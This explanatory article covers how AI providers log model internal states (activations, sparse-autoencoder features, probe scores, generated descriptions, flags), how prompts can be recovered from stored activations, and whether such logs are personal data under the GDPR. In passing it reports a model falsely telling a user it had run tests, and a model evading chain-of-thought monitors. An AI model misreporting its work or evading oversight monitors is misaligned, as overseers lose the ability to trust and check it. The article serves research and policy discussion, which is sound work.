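# Logged internal states of AI models: privacy status and disclosure in litigation

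## What are logged internal states, and who records them?

Logged internal states are stored records of what a language model computes while it handles a piece of text. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude. The companies that run them can save the text that goes in and comes out. They can also save some of the numbers the model computes in between, or the output of a second program that interprets those numbers, such as a score for harmful intent or a label like "deception" or "user is distressed". In 2026, several AI companies described using such readings to catch misuse by customers and to study misbehaviour by their own models.

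Some of these records concern identifiable people, and some might matter in a lawsuit. No known court ruling deals with them, so their legal position has to be inferred from general rules and decisions about similar material, especially chat logs. The provider, the company that develops a model, may hold these records, and so may a deployer, an organisation such as a clinic or a bank that uses the model in its own service.

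### Five kinds of record

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, usually thousands long, called an activation or internal state. An activation reflects the token, the words before it and what the model is likely to write next, though a person cannot read any of this from the raw numbers. The software running the model normally overwrites activations once they are no longer needed. A **raw activation record** exists only if somebody adds code that copies the numbers into storage. Each row would hold a conversation identifier, the token's position, the layer number and the activation.

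A **feature record** comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that researchers train on a large collection of activations. It learns to rebuild each activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a fixed list of numbers called a feature, and each a is that feature's strength for the current token. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, so a few features account for each activation. Researchers label a feature after looking up the texts in which it is strongest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, includes the labels "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A row in a feature record would hold the token's position and the feature's number, label and strength.

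A feature's label describes what the feature usually responds to in other texts, so it can mislead in a particular case. Anthropic's staff discarded groups of results in which a feature was active because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. A row labeled "deception" may therefore come from the model reading or writing a story about deception.

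A **probe score** is the output of a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations from examples they have already sorted, such as harmful and harmless requests. In the simplest design the probe multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write the score of a text with n tokens as an average:

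f = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation for token j and w is the list of weights. A further function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

A probe's result depends heavily on how it combines its readings across tokens. Suppose ten neighbouring tokens in a text of 2,000 score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.005. Kramár and colleagues also tried a design that averages within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest value, which gives the same text a score of 1. A useful row would therefore name the probe, its version and how it combines readings, along with the number. Some probes produce one score per request and others one per token, like the probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the company Reflection AI (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026).

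A **generated description** is a sentence that a second model writes to describe an activation. Anthropic called its tool for this an "activation verbalizer" in April 2026, and by September it was using what it calls a natural language autoencoder. A log row would hold the token's position and the sentence. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's descriptions may contain made-up details. It treats a concept as solidly supported only when the concept appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

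A **flag** is a stored yes-or-no alert. Kramár and colleagues write it as 1 when the probe score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A row in the log needs little more than a time, a conversation identifier, the name of the probe and the word "yes". The company chooses the threshold, and a lower one would flag more of the same conversations. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe would flag at most 5% of a test set of harmless sessions.

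"Internal-state record" is the common name for all five.

### An invented example

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's AI assistant, "Can I stop taking sertraline now that I feel better?" Sertraline is an antidepressant. The clinic is the deployer, and the assistant runs on a provider's model. The monitoring system stores all five kinds of record, each with the patient's account number, 40718, and the time, 09:14 on 3 November 2026. The clinic has a register that links account numbers to names, but the provider has no copy. This example and the values below are invented.

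| Record | What one row might hold, beside "40718, 09:14" |
|---|---|
| Raw activation record | Token 7, layer 40: 0.13, −1.92, 0.04 and 8,189 further numbers |
| Feature record | Token 7: "antidepressant medication", strength 6.1; "ending treatment", strength 3.8 |
| Probe score | "User distress" probe, version 3, token 7: 0.62 |
| Generated description | "A patient planning to end treatment for depression without telling the doctor" |
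| Flag | "User distress", threshold 0.60: yes |

The patient wrote nothing about keeping the plan from a doctor. The description may reflect something real in the activation, or the second model may have invented that detail. The distress flag depends on a margin of 0.02. The raw numbers look meaningless, though researchers have had some success in recovering a user's words from such lists.

### What storage costs

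The five kinds of record differ enormously in size, and this largely determines which of them a company could afford to keep for all its customers. Take a model that computes 8,192 numbers per token at each of 80 layers, and stores each number in 2 bytes. For a conversation of 2,000 tokens:

- one activation takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes;
- one layer of the conversation takes 16,384 × 2,000 bytes, or about 33 MB;
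- all 80 layers take about 2.6 GB;
- one 4-byte probe score per token takes 4 × 2,000 bytes, or 8 KB.

The scores take up about as much room as the conversation itself, since an English token averages roughly four characters. At a million such conversations a day, a provider would add 8 GB daily by saving the scores, 33 TB by saving a single layer, or 2.6 PB by saving every layer. Feature records fall between the scores and a single layer in size. If fifty features are active per token and each takes 6 bytes, the records for one conversation take up 600 KB.

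Cost is therefore a good reason not to save raw activations from all traffic, but hardly a reason to discard scores and flags. A company may also not need to save activations, because it can recompute them. Alfano and colleagues obtained the activations for training their probe by running recorded text through a frozen copy of the model. Anyone who keeps the text and the same version of the model can do the same, apart from small rounding differences. A company loses this ability if it deletes either one.

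### Who computes these readings, and who keeps them

A probe can compute a score from a model's activation and let the answer proceed without any record being kept. Public documents contain much more information about computing these scores than about storing them.

Probes appeal to providers because they use activations the model has already computed and add only a small calculation, whereas running a second language model on every conversation can double the cost. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their combined design, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones, fewer than one request in ten, to a language model. Google put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini. The researchers also checked their classifiers for false alarms on user traffic from which identifying details had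 been redacted, so a probe can process customers' words during a conversation and again in later testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a probe that screens all Fable traffic and escalates whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's output into account. On most interfaces a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the probe's output directly affects the service customers get. The two-stage arrangement follows earlier research in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), where running a low-compute check on all exchanges and a more intensive one on suspicious exchanges cut computing overhead by a factor of 5.4. Adding activation probes improved detection. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2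 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

There are some signs that Anthropic keeps part of the output. To measure false alarms, it drew a sample of traffic "from our monitoring linear probes" and had a language model grade it, using an aggregation method meant to protect privacy. This suggests that the traffic, and some record of how the probes had sorted it, remained available for at least a while. Anthropic's published retention periods are up to two years for the text of chats that its automated systems flag as violating its usage policy, and up to seven years for the chats' "trust and safety classification scores". That phrase would naturally cover probe scores, but it could equally describe the output of a classifier that reads only text. If it does cover probe scores, Anthropic could keep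 them five years longer than the text.

Large business customers may have a different arrangement. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* (2 September 2026) reports that automated monitoring for these customers runs on their own cloud systems. The deployer would then presumably hold any scores the monitoring left behind. In the clinic example, the clinic would hold both the log and the patient register.

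Reflection AI's probe gives a harm score to every token, rather than one to each request, while the company's Beam model is running, so an alert can go off partway through an answer. Alfano and colleagues described the probe in November 2026 and built it into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving language models. With 64 simultaneous users and one extra processor for the probe, SGLang's output slowed by only 0.6%. Saving the scores for a 2,000-token conversation takes the 8 KB worked out above. The training data included data from deployment as well as synthetic and purchased sessions.

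The monitoring that OpenAI has described publicly relies more on text. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all outside customers' use of the model with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour, in a system modelled on its internal one. The internal system covers the model's full sessions, including its chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. Those notes are text, so they fall outside the five kinds of record. OpenAI may come to rely less on text, because the card also reports that under adversarial testing GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its chain of thought, and OpenAI concludes that auditing needs methods that look beyond it.

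The most detailed readings that companies have described come from research, mostly on material other than customer traffic. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Its researchers had selected features for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task), deception, distress and similar concepts. They recorded the highest strength each feature reached in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that value fell in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another AI system sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. A flag means that a reading was unusually high and does not establish that deception took place.

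For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated descriptions for transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already marked as concerning. In one transcript, the model told a user that a new version of a game-playing program "wins decisively" in its tests, though the model had run no tests. The descriptions at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Anthropic stored at least some of these descriptions, since it printed several in its report. Most, but not all, of the people in such transcripts are simulated. The April work also covered sessions in which Anthropic's staff used its coding assistant, and a log of those sessions would concern real employees.

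Smaller operators depend on the defaults of the software they install. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a free library for running probes on live traffic. Its logging tools record an activation's shape and number type but not its values. For the clinic's patient, that entry would read something like "8,192 numbers, 32-bit", the same as for every other patient. The tool that sends logs to outside services also redacts the prompt text by default. The logs do include the probe's verdicts, which Khatri notes are derived from what the user wrote. The documentation advises operators to disclose what they monitor and to keep it only as long as necessary. Operators can still write a probe that collects the raw values.

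Two details of the library affect how such a log should be read. When a background probe falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest activations waiting in the queue. A gap in the readings therefore need not mean that someone deleted anything. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, 529 of 1,008 activations went unread. The software also sends a flag to the log after five consecutive timeouts or errors in certain probes. This flag indicates a broken probe and is not evidence about the user. *Undercurrent* is a young project, at version 0.1, and its defaults do not show what the large providers do.

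### Three legal questions

A log like the clinic's raises three separate legal questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

- *Is it personal data?* In EU law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If the rows qualify, the patient has rights over them and the organisation in charge of them has duties, whether or not anybody ever goes to court.
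- *Can someone demand it?* In a US lawsuit each side can compel the other to hand over relevant material, a stage known as discovery. Regulators have powers of their own to ask for records.
- *Can a court use it as evidence?* This is the question of admissibility, and it turns largely on whether the record is reliable and what it would prove.

If the provider deletes the account numbers and times from its copy of the log, the rows might no longer be personal data in its hands. This is an inference, and it depends on what else could identify the patient. An opponent in a lawsuit might still be entitled to the rows, because under settled law in the US federal courts, material need not be admissible to be discoverable. A patient who sued over bad advice about sertraline might therefore obtain the sentence about not telling the doctor, but the judge might keep it from the jury because no one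 can show that it is accurate.

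## What can be read back from a stored internal state?

A raw activation record can reveal as much as the conversation it came from. Someone who also has the model can search for the text that produces the stored numbers. In experiments on small and medium-sized models, such searches have recovered short prompts word for word. The other kinds of record hold less of the text, though several contain a conclusion about the user in plain English.

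### Why different prompts leave different activations

Many researchers assumed that a language model discards part of its input on the way through its layers, because several of its operations can turn different inputs into the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens to whole prompts. Let r(s) be the final-layer activation at the last token of a prompt s. With probability one,

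s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. Mathematicians call such a function injective. The probability refers to the random numbers from which training starts, so the theorem covers every prompt in practically every trained model.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This function is smooth in a strong enough sense that it is either zero for every possible choice of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the two activations differ. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. The researchers show that this probability stays zero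 after training, because ordinary training steps cannot compress a region with volume into a set without volume.

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, if their components are smooth. An engineer could deliberately build an exception, for instance by giving two tokens identical representations. The proof also doesn't cover rounding, which real models do constantly, so the experiments matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues tested six models, comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a match and found no matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. Models whose weights had been rounded to 4 or 8 bits produced no matches either.

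### Recovering a prompt token by token

Recovering the text from a unique activation requires a search. The recovery method, called SIPIT, works because the activation at each position in these models depends only on the token there and the ones before it. Someone who knows the first few tokens can therefore run the model with each possible next token and see which one reproduces the stored activation.

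Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words, "stop", "keep" and "sertraline", and each activation consists of only two numbers. A log holds (0.2, 0.9) for the first position and (−0.5, 0.4) for the second. The search runs as follows, with invented values.

| Position | Text tried | Activation computed | Matches the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | (0.2, 0.9) | yes |
| 1 | keep | (0.7, −0.1) | no |
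| 1 | sertraline | (−0.4, 0.3) | no |
| 2 | stop stop | (0.1, 0.6) | no |
| 2 | stop keep | (0.8, 0.2) | no |
| 2 | stop sertraline | (−0.5, 0.4) | yes |

The prompt was "stop sertraline". The search takes at most 3 + 3 = 6 trials, compared with 9 for trying every two-word prompt. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the search takes at most T × V trials, while the number of possible prompts is V to the power T. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Recovering a 20-token prompt therefore takes at most about a million trials, although there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length.

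SIPIT shortens the search further by calculating which candidates are most promising. On GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. About ten of these prompts were random token strings, so the method does not depend on ordinary English text. It also made no errors on 10-token prompts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight, where it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

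The searcher needs the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. A provider that logs a full layer has both. A clinic that stores activations from a provider's closed model lacks the weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open model. If the log begins at the patient's first word, the searcher presumably also needs the clinic's preceding instructions, since they affect every later activation.

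A prompt is much harder to recover from a log that keeps only the last token's activation. In principle that activation determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a network on 500,000 pairs of GPT-2 activations and texts to predict the text from the activation. It predicted 7.8% of the tokens correctly and recovered no complete text. But anyone who has the model and suspects that a patient typed a certain sentence can check by running that sentence through the model and comparing the resulting activation with the logged one.

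### Which words are easiest to recover

A slower method gives a better idea of which words leak. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) started from an arbitrary list of numbers standing for the unknown token and adjusted it step by step until the model's activation came close to the stored one. They then looked for the nearest real token. They tested this on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 100 passages of English web text, each 10 tokens long. They recovered 73% of the passages exactly with 1,000 steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 96% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 and was at least 27 times as fast. On larger samples, the two settings of the slower method recovered 66.9% and 97.5%.

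Most errors were in common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2 represents these by very similar numbers, so a small inaccuracy is enough to confuse them. Names, technical terms and digits were almost always correct. In the patient's question, "sertraline" would probably be easier to recover than "that". Exact-match rates therefore understate the exposure, because a passage with one wrong "the" counts as a failure.

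The searcher can also tell whether a recovery has worked without seeing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski ran each recovered text through the model again and added up the differences between the resulting activations and the stored ones. By the end of a passage, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. This check could matter if somebody offered recovered text as evidence.

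The texts recovered exactly were short, and the largest model had 8 billion weights. The patient's question is about as short as the test passages, but recovering a long conversation with a frontier model would take many more trials, each requiring more computation. The theorem does not depend on the model's size.

### Adding noise before storage

An operator could try to obscure the activation by adding random noise before saving it. The log would then hold x + ξ instead of x, where ξ is a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The operator chooses how much noise to add in each direction. In May 2026 Bell reported on 1,536 such settings across 32 model-layer combinations from five models, including GPT-2 Small and Mistral-7B.

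Bell tested each setting for usefulness and privacy. A setting passed the usefulness test if the model, continuing from the noisy activation, predicted the same next token as before at least half the time. It passed the privacy test if an attacker who saw one noisy activation, taken from the last token of a short passage, failed at least half the time to pick that passage out of 50,000 candidates. None of the 1,536 settings passed both tests, even when Bell lowered the usefulness threshold to 20%. At 10%, only three passed, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small.

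The attacker in these tests knew how the noise had been designed and could discount the noisiest directions. This knowledge made a great difference in a smaller test on Mistral-7B. One carefully aimed design cut an uninformed attacker's success rate to 7%, but the informed attacker still succeeded every time. Simpler designs that disturbed the model about as much left the uninformed attacker's success rate at 93% to 95%.

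Another design protected the text at all 32 points. It adds the most noise to the numbers that matter least for the model's predictions. At high strength, it held the attacker's success rate to 0.1% or less but left the activations nearly useless to the model. Bell also tried this design against a network that saw the activations at every position of one GPT-2 Small layer. Without noise, the network recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly. Equal noise in all directions reduced this to 22.6%, though the network still got 95% of individual tokens right. With the uneven noise, it recovered no passages.

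These results do not rule out noise as a defence. They cover only Gaussian noise, and Bell leaves other methods, such as coarser rounding, as open questions. The usefulness test also suits an activation that the model will go on using. A log kept for oversight may only need to give the same probe score later, which is an easier requirement to meet. Bell did not test whether noise can hide the words while preserving one score. A specially designed model combined moderate usefulness with moderate privacy, but it was worse at predicting text.

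### Whether lists of features reveal the text

Anyone can learn a good deal from a feature record without any attack, just by reading labels such as "antidepressant medication". It is less clear whether the patient's exact words can be recovered from it. A search found no published attempts to recover text from a sparse autoencoder's feature lists.

The nearest evidence comes from models that are divided into sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which picks 4 of 32 experts at each of 24 layers. They recorded only which experts the model picked, not the strength of each selection or any activations. A decoder trained on 100 million tokens of text paired with these records recovered 91.2% of the tokens in new 32-token passages.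 A simpler decoder that looked at each token in isolation recovered 63.1%.

One layer's choice of experts has 35,960 possible outcomes, or about 15 bits of information, so a token's full list across all 24 layers can hold at most 363 bits, or 45 bytes. The feature record estimated earlier, with fifty features per token, takes 300 bytes. A feature list is therefore more than large enough to hold the information that identifies a token, though it may not contain it, and it usually covers only one layer. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test longer passages systematically or try their decoder on a different model. They advise operators not to log expert choices unless they protect the logs as they would the text itself.

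*Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures* (2024), however, reports that image-recognition networks with sparse layers, in which few units are active at once, made it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the input pictures. This result may not carry over to feature records for text, because the inputs were pictures and the sparse layers were part of the network itself.

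The input text might also be recovered by first rebuilding the activation. Someone who has the sparse autoencoder can do this from the stored feature strengths, but only approximately, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their search tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates at each position. Whether a feature record is that accurate is unknown, and a log that keeps only a few selected features surely is not.

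### What probes infer about the user

Probes can also produce information that the user never stated. The best-known demonstration is *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations in which they played users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They gave each conversation to Llama-2-Chat-13B, now an old model, added a line such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained probes on the activation at that line's last token. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the model has an internal representation of its user.

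In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Garg tested how much of this accuracy could be achieved from the text alone. Garg trained simple classifiers on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, without using a language model. These classifiers did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Probe on activations | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
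| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The recovery experiments show that an activation carries the words of the prompt, so a probe can score well by picking up those words. When counting word fragments works equally well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has inferred anything about the user. The equal scores don't show that the model has inferred nothing either, because the role-played users had been written to reveal the attribute, which left the probes almost no room to do better than the word-fragment counts. Chen and colleagues also had separate evidence, which the reanalysis did not test. When they altered the activations to indicate low socioeconomic status, the chatbot told a user that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before the change.

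Garg's result weakens a claim about the model, but the dispute changes little for the person whose account number is on the log. Suppose the clinic's log contained the entry "40718: older adult, 0.91". Staff could read this description of the patient and act on it, whether the probe had detected the model's view of the user or merely a mention of grandchildren.

A user attribute read from a stored internal state may well be wrong. When 19 real people used the system built by Chen and colleagues, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns, well below the figures for invented users. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found one source of such errors in 14,000 simulated conversations with three open models. Stereotyped topics shifted the models' internal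 reading of the user, most strongly for gender and race. In all three models, this could produce a gender reading that contradicted what the user had said at the start. For example, a man who states his gender and then asks about clothing design might appear in a log as a woman.

### Ranking the five kinds of record

The table ranks the records by how much of a conversation someone could learn from them. Only the top ranking is based on direct experiments, and the rest of the order is inferred from what each record contains.

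| Rank | Record | What it can reveal | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw activation record, all positions of a layer | The exact prompt, and whatever probes can infer from it | The model's weights, or a suitable probe |
| 2 | Feature record | Topics and apparent attributes, token by token; perhaps much of the wording | Nothing for the labels; the wording is untested |
| 3 | Generated description | The gist of a passage, possibly with invented details | Nothing |
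| 4 | Probe score | The apparent degree of one property | The name of the probe |
| 5 | Flag | Whether one score passed a threshold | The name of the probe |

Raw activations can also be tested later for new attributes, whereas a probe score measures only the attribute its designer chose. A company could train a probe for age next year and run it on activations saved today, even though nobody was interested in the user's age at the time.

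The order can change with the details of the log. A full set of generated descriptions may reveal more than a raw activation record that covers only one token. Probe scores would reveal more if a company saved one for every token at full precision. Someone with the model and the probe could then try SIPIT's search on the scores, looking for the next token that produces the recorded score. No experiment cited here tested this, and small rounding differences between machines might make it fail. Rounding the scores to two decimal places, as in the clinic's log, would make the search far harder. Two decimal places allow only 101 values from 0 to 1, so about 500 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would fit each score on average.

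A record that ranks low can still be harmful. The flag in the clinic's log is a single "yes", but it is stored beside an account number and the words "user distress". By contrast, the raw activations from a request for a pancake recipe reveal only a pancake recipe. Whether the law treats either record as personal data depends largely on who can connect it to a person.

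## Are these records personal data under European law?

All five kinds of record in the sertraline example are very probably personal data when the clinic holds them, because the clinic can look up whose account number 40718 is. This is less certain for the provider, which has no copy of the register, and for labels that describe the model rather than the patient. The relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, so it applies to an American provider offering such services even if the provider keeps its logs in America.

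Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations bind the courts of every member state, has interpreted this definition in cases about an exam script, asylum files, internet addresses and shareholders' comments. The holdings below are settled law unless marked otherwise, but their application to the clinic's log is inference.

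### Information about a human being

The phrase "any information" is broad. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that it covers opinions and assessments as well as objective facts, whether or not they are sensitive. The form of the information does not matter either. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) points out that a JPEG or MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read its contents directly. On that view, the 8,192 numbers in a raw activation record are information too.

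False statements about a person also count as personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be pointless if inaccurate statements fell outside the definition. The clinic's generated description can therefore be personal data even if part of it is invented.

European data protection law gives rights only to natural persons, meaning living human beings, so a language model has no such rights over records of its own states.

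### What links a record to the patient

The words "relating to" have caused more argument. In 2010, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked the examining institute for all the personal data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish data protection commissioner sided with the institute. The CJEU ruled that the script was personal data. It held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers reflected his knowledge and reasoning, the institute had collected them to evaluate him, and the result could affect his entry into the profession. The court found that the examiner's comments were also Nowak's personal data, for much the same reasons.

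A probe score resembles an examiner's comment, since both record an assessment of what somebody wrote. Information needs only one link to a person, through its content, purpose or effect, as the court confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025, available on Lexploria). That case concerned comments by former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. The comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed those people's views, so the court saw no need to examine purpose or effect. The patient's words "now that I feel better" are a personal view of this kind.

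The table applies the test to the clinic's log.

| Record | Likely link to the patient | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation record | Content: a search can recover the patient's question from it | Nobody can read the numbers directly |
| Feature record | Content: "antidepressant medication", "ending treatment" | The labels name topics, and the patient may be asking for a friend |
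| Probe score | Content and purpose: it measures the patient's apparent distress | It may measure only the wording |
| Generated description | Content: it describes the patient's supposed plan | It describes an activation, perhaps wrongly |
| Flag | Content, and effect if staff or software act on it | It is a single yes or no |

None of these arguments looks strong while the account number is attached to the record. Even if the patient was asking for a friend, the feature record shows what the patient asked about at 09:14. The definition does not require the information to be important, so it also covers a logged request for a pancake recipe.

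### The argument that a label describes only the machine's reasoning

A provider could build a better defence on *YS and others*, a 2014 CJEU judgment. Three asylum seekers in the Netherlands had asked to see the "minute" in their files, an internal document in which an official recorded the applicant's details and analysed how the law applied to them. The court held that details such as name, birth date and religion were personal data, but that the legal analysis was not. The analysis might contain personal data, but as a whole it was information about how the authority had assessed and applied the law. The court added that an applicant could not check the analysis for accuracy and have it corrected, as one can with a birth date, and that access to it would serve government transparency rather than the applicant's privacy.

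By analogy, the provider might argue that the patient's words are personal data but the model's "analysis" of them is not, because a feature record or generated description is information about how the model processed a question.

*Nowak* leaves less room for this defence. An examiner's comments are an analysis too, and the court held that they were the candidate's personal data. It contrasted them with the legal analysis in *YS* because a candidate might have reason to check them, for example if the institute had mixed up two scripts. It also held that whether something is personal data cannot depend on the right of access that would follow. This is hard to reconcile with *YS*, where the court reasoned partly from what access would achieve.

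A distress score is closer to the examiner's comment, because the patient could object that the score belongs to another account or that the message was calm. *YS* would more plausibly protect the probe's weights and threshold, which are the method of assessment and are the same for every patient.

The ruling in *YS* also drew criticism at the time. In *Access to Personal Data and the Right to Good Governance*, Brouwer and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) argued that officials would struggle to separate the personal data in an analysis from the rest of it. They also objected to the court's narrow view of the purpose of data protection, which includes reducing the imbalance of power between people and the organisations that hold files on them. They preferred the approach of the EU's national regulators, who had said in 2007 that information can relate to someone if it is likely to affect that person's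 rights or interests. They saw that the ruling had consequences for commercial profiles, in which companies analyse personal data to create new data about the same person, a description that also fits a log of probe scores well.

### Who can identify the patient?

A record that relates to a person is personal data only if that person is identified or identifiable. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret the law, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Factors in judging that likelihood include the cost, the time required and the technology available.

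The clinic has the register, so it can identify the patient in seconds. Whether the engineer who reads the log also has access to the register makes no difference. In *Nowak*, the CJEU considered it irrelevant whether the examiner knew whose script they were marking, because the institute could match the candidate number to a name.

For the provider, the nearest precedent is *Breyer* (2016). German federal websites had stored visitors' dynamic IP addresses, numbers that an internet access provider assigns to a customer's connection for a limited time. Only the access provider could match an address to a customer. The CJEU nevertheless held that the addresses could be personal data for the website operator, because the operator had a legal route to the customer's name. *ECJ paves the way for analysis and evaluation of pseudonymised data*, a legal commentary, explains that after a cyberattack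 the operator could contact the competent authority, which could obtain the customer's details from the access provider.

Much therefore depends on the contract between the provider and the clinic. If it entitles the provider to ask who is behind an account when it suspects misuse, the provider has a legal means of identifying the user, similar to the one in *Breyer*. If the contract and medical confidentiality rules both forbid the clinic to answer, the provider probably does not have that means. *EDPS v SRB* repeats the general rule that a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

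The same judgment deals with pseudonymised data, which nobody can link to a person without additional information kept elsewhere. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected the Banco Popular comments and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the SRB had the key matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that it was sharing their comments with Deloitte. The EDPS argued that pseudonymised data remain personal data for everyone as long as the key exists somewhere.

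The CJEU rejected that argument. It held that the pseudonymised comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by comparing the comments with other data. But the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had to inform the commenters about recipients when it collected the comments, even if the data would not be personal data for Deloitte. The court sent the case back to the lower court without finding that Deloitte had met both conditions.

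The clinic's provider is somewhat like Deloitte, since it has the number 40718 and no register. But there are reasons to doubt it could meet the conditions.

- The patient may type a name, an address or a date of birth, and the provider processes the whole conversation.
- The provider may act for the clinic as a processor, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf. The Supervisor argued that Deloitte was a processor and that its position should therefore not be separated from the SRB's. The CJEU did not decide this point, as Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, explains.
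- The provider may send scores back to the clinic, for instance on a monitoring dashboard. In an earlier case about vehicle identification numbers, the CJEU held that data can become personal, indirectly, for a holder who makes them available to someone able to identify the person.

Stalla-Bourdillon reads the judgment as requiring anyone who claims that data are anonymous to show that re-identification can reasonably be ruled out. She also warns against downplaying "singling out" (distinguishing one person from all others) where it could harm that person. A provider that blocks account 40718 after a monitoring flag has acted against one particular patient without learning the patient's name. Recital 26 lists singling out among the means of identification, and Article 4(1) mentions identification numbers. It is less settled whether an account number is enough to identify someone when nobody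 at the provider could link it to a name.

### Activations with and without the model's weights

If the provider stores one layer's raw activations for every position in the patient's question, it can recover the question with the search described earlier, because it also has the model's weights. If the account number is attached, the activations are at least as personal as a transcript with the same number, so they should count as personal data if the transcript does.

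Suppose a university receives the same numbers without the account number, the time or the weights. If the model is closed, the university cannot run the search, so under *EDPS v SRB* the numbers may well not be personal data for the university. The provider would still be handling personal data when it prepared and sent the file, just as the SRB was. The university's position would change if the provider later published the weights, or if the model had been open from the start.

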